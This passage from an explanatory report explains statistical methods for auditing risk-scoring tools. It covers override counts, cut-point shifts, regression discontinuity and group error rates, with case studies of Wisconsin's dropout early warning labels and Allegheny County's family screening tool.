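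Five tests use these records.

### Outcomes and overrides in each cell

The Bureau of Justice Assistance advises courts to track how many people fall into each cell of a matrix, whether they get the response it suggests, and how often they succeed. Overall averages can hide a problem in one cell. Suppose officers override the matrix for 100 of 1,000 people, and 90 of those overrides make the response stricter for people in a single cell of 150. The overall override rate is only 10%, but most people in that cell get a stricter response than the matrix suggests.

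Overrides may also correct the tool's mistakes. A glitch once made the Allegheny Family Screening Tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores they saw.

Outcomes in each cell are harder to interpret. If 12% of people miss court in both a cell with weekly meetings and a cell with only reminders, the meetings may have no effect, or they may have lowered a higher risk to 12%.

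### Moving a cut point by one

The auditor reclassifies past cases after raising each cut point by one point, then again after lowering it by one. The auditor counts the people who change category and records which groups they belong to and what response they would have received. If many people change category, small data-entry errors probably decide many cases.

Allegheny County's tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data. Lowering a cut point from 18 to 17 would therefore raise the share of children above it from 15% to 20%. But the county uses the highest score in the household. If the scores of three siblings were independent, 39% of such households would have a child at 18 or above, and 49% would have one at 17 or above. The same one-point change would then affect twice as large a share of households as of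 children. (Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real figures would be lower.)

### Comparing people on either side of the line

The supervision study used a regression discontinuity to measure the effect of crossing a cut point. If Y is the outcome, S the score and c the cut point, that effect is

τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s].

This is the average outcome just above the line minus the average outcome just below it. To estimate it, the auditor takes everyone whose score is within a small distance h of c, called the bandwidth, and fits

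Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c) + error,

where D is 1 for people above the line and 0 for people below it. The gap at c between the lines fitted on either side is τ. If 20% of people just below the line have the event and 16% of people just above it do, τ is −4 percentage points.

The result is only as good as these conditions:

- Nothing else that affects the outcome jumps at the line. In Kentucky, the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction did.
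- Nobody can choose a person's side of the line. An officer who takes off a point to spare someone breaks this condition, and an unusual number of cases just below the line is a warning sign.
- The score has enough different values near the line. A scale from 1 to 6 has too few.
- Crossing the line changes the response for enough people. At one cut point in the MDRC study, it changed whether about 28 people in 100 were supervised. An auditor can divide τ by 0.28 to estimate the effect on those 28, but only if the label affects people solely through supervision.

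### Error rates by group at every cut point

In the earlier example, the medium tier held 150 people each from groups A and D. Group A had more people at 9% risk, and group D had more at 21%. Suppose the two groups are equally common in the low and high tiers. The table shows this perfectly calibrated tool's errors at three cut points. "Needless" is the share of people without the event who get the response, and "missed" is the share of people with the event who don't get the response.

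| Response starts at | Needless, A | Needless, D | Missed, A | Missed, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk | 7.8% | 7.9% | 70% | 73% |
| 21% risk | 16.5% | 25.6% | 48% | 35% |
| 9% risk | 36.7% | 35.9% | 30% | 27% |

An auditor who checked only the highest cut point would find almost no gap in needless responses, but the gap is 9 points at the next cut point and slightly reverses at the lowest. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, note that such measures assess a model together with a decision rule, so the model can look more or less fair when only the cutoff changes. They propose comparing the sizes of the prediction errors instead. That is useful for judging a model, but the decision rule affects how people are treated, so an institution also needs the table.

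The auditor should also report how uncertain each gap is. With about 450 people without the event in each group, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from about 4 to 14 points. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found no estimate of variability for 75% of the results.

### Changing the output format

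The triage experiments with letters and prose showed that a language model's advice can depend on the format of the answer. An auditor can test this by running the same cases many times in the format the institution uses and in another. Repeats are necessary because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot rates a case "urgent" in 14 of 20 runs with letters and 15 of 20 with prose, the format makes little difference but the category is unstable. If the counts are 19 and 5, the format probably matters a lot.

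A points sheet always gives the same total for the same answers, so an audit would vary what staff see. An agency could show the category to a random half of its workers and the number to the rest. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would come from the display.

### Wisconsin's dropout labels

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether Wisconsin's "high risk" label helped students graduate. The state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 facts, such as attendance, test scores and family income. It then added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to get an upper and a lower figure. It labeled students "high risk" if the upper figure was below 0.785, "low risk" if the lower figure was above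 0.785, and "moderate" otherwise. The state had chosen 0.785 to balance the number of students in each category. It recommended, but did not require, that schools help high-risk students first.

The labels separated students well by how likely they were to graduate on time. Among about 215,000 eighth graders, nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80.

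But the scores ranked white and nonwhite students differently even when they were equally likely to graduate. At a graduation rate of 80%, white students had scores of around 0.35 and nonwhite students had scores closer to 0.60. A lower score meant greater urgency, so a school that worked down the list would have reached the white students first.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the labels by running a regression discontinuity at each cut point. They included students within 0.01 of the cut point, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

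| Change of label | Students | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The design passed the usual checks. Scores did not bunch at the cutoff, and students on either side had similar attendance, incomes and rates of disability. The estimated effect of the "high" label was 5.7 points with half the bandwidth and 2.4 points with double the bandwidth, and neither was statistically significant. The label may have helped a lot or not at all, and the estimate is weak evidence about students with much lower scores.

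Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Each model ranked students by risk, and among the 11% it ranked most at risk, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points in either group, both models lead to the same number of extra graduates. The researchers acknowledge that the second model would often miss struggling students in good schools. But the state could use it to direct smaller classes or better facilities to whole schools, and just five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts.

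A label can affect students in ways that graduation rates don't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student said of the "high risk" label, "you're not even giving them a chance".

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told The Markup in September 2023 that it was studying its warning systems and considering changes. It withdrew the data on October 12. In a letter to school districts, it called this a pause to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students. In August 2026, its page on the *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still described the future of the systems as under evaluation.

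### The household score in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool now predicts only removal from home. The first version also predicted repeat reports, but the county dropped that outcome because it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Staff use the tool for reports of neglect and similar concerns, since state law already requires them to investigate allegations of abuse.

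If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the report enters the "high-risk protocol", and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the tool recommends no investigation. For all other reports, staff decide whether to investigate.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, audited these rules in *The Devil is in the Details*. The county gave the auditors records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of output from 2021. The auditors combined children's scores in different ways for the 2010 to 2014 reports and compared the results.

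When each child kept an individual score, Black and non-Black families had similar shares at almost every score. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. Household size didn't explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

The rule can also move attention away from the child in the report. Suppose someone reports concern about a 5-year-old who scores 5, and whose 10-year-old and 15-year-old siblings score 10 and 18. The 15-year-old's score puts the whole family in the high-risk protocol. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured accuracy for households, which is closer to how the county used the tool, it was sometimes lower and the racial gaps were sometimes wider.

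The auditors also tested the model's inputs by removing juvenile probation records. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such records who were labeled high risk fell by more than 10%. Auditors who compared only the AUCs would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

The reports in this audit predate the tool, so they show whom the rule would have selected, but not whom the county investigated or whether the investigations did harm. In an early study of the tool in use, supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory investigations.

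The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by publication. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later published a defense of the tool that doesn't list the audit among its references. The department says the tool reduced racial disparities. In one study it cites, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports.

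Both findings can be true. The county's figure compares children with similar scores, while the audit compares how many families in each group reach a high score. A tool can lead workers to treat families with similar scores more equally and still give high scores to more Black families.

The county's other evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarizes a study by Stanford researchers that compared reports from before the tool with reports from October 2019 to March 2021. The racial gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% among abuse reports, for which staff didn't use the tool. Something besides the tool had probably changed, and the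 later period includes the first year of the pandemic.

In January 2023, the Pittsburgh public radio station WESA carried a report that federal civil rights attorneys were interested in the tool after several complaints (WESA, 2023). In October 2026, the county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still listed the tool as in use.

### Too few people near the line

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a response lowers the event rate from 15% to 12%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of people needed on each side is

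n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.03²,

or about 2,030. This is for a simple comparison, such as a randomized trial. A regression discontinuity has to estimate the slope of a line on each side as well, which multiplies the number by about four if scores are spread evenly. The auditor then needs around 8,100 people on each side, all of them close to the cut point.

Overrides further raise the number of people needed. If the response changes for only half of the people who cross the line, the difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, and even the simple comparison needs about 8,500 people on each side.

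Wisconsin had 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% of them were close enough to the "high" cutoff to help estimate the label's effect. Judging by the width of its confidence interval, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the label raised the graduation rate by about 10 percentage points or more. Few school programs raise graduation that much, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the label failed.

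Most counties have far less data. The Allegheny evaluation included about 20,000 children over 17 months. If 5% of them received each score, an auditor comparing children who scored 17 with children who scored 18 would need more than 11 years to collect 8,100 children at each score. Counties with the same tool and the same responses could pool their records. A county could also randomize the response for people near the cut point, which removes the need to fit the slopes. Counting overrides or moving a cut point on past cases takes much less data, so a small agency shouldn't skip those tests for lack of data.

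### Outcomes that the response hides

Detention prevents most of the events that a pretrial tool predicts, so nobody can see which detained people would have had an event if released. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 30 of the 100 people in its high tier would have the event if a court released them all. The court detains 60 people, including 24 of those 30, and 6 of the 40 it releases have the event. An auditor who looks only at the people released finds a rate of 15% and may conclude that the tool's estimate is double the true risk. Counting everyone detained as having no event gives 6%, which is even less accurate. Without more assumptions, an auditor can conclude from the records only that the rate is between 6% and 66%.

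Atif and Giudici note that lenders have the same problem, because they can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If courts or lenders assign cases at random, an auditor can narrow the range by comparing strict judges or loan officers with lenient ones.

A helpful response can make a good prediction look wrong. If every "high risk" student had received excellent tutoring and graduated, DEWS would have seemed useless as a forecast. The Allegheny tool has the opposite problem, because a high score can help bring about the removal it predicts. The county hides the score from investigators, but the score has already helped decide whether to investigate. Injuries recorded by hospitals, which the Colorado trial used, are a better outcome to measure because the agency doesn't decide them.

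### Who has access, and who is independent

Evaluators with the best access to an agency's records often depend on that agency. Allegheny County commissioned the Stanford evaluation and supplied the data. For an earlier evaluation, the county decided against a randomized trial "primarily for practical reasons", according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). An evaluator on contract can't easily reverse a choice like that. The ACLU could choose its own questions, but it worked with what the county sent and couldn't make the county answer. Perdomo and colleagues got data and models from Wisconsin's education department, but the department had no systematic record of how schools responded to the labels.

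Journalists can sometimes use public records laws to get data for an audit. In *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, Feathers asked Wisconsin for the number of students of each race in each risk category, by district and year. These counts show how often students of each race get each label without identifying anyone, as long as the groups aren't tiny. They can't support a regression discontinuity, which requires individual scores and outcomes. Public records laws generally don't cover private companies such as OpenAI, so outsiders can't use them to get its figures on bans and police referrals.

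Before an agency starts using a tool, its contract could give an outside auditor access to individual records under privacy rules, require both sides to agree on the tests before anyone sees the outcomes, and let the auditor publish the results whatever they are. The contract should also set a deadline for the agency's reply and name the official who can suspend a response that a category triggers.
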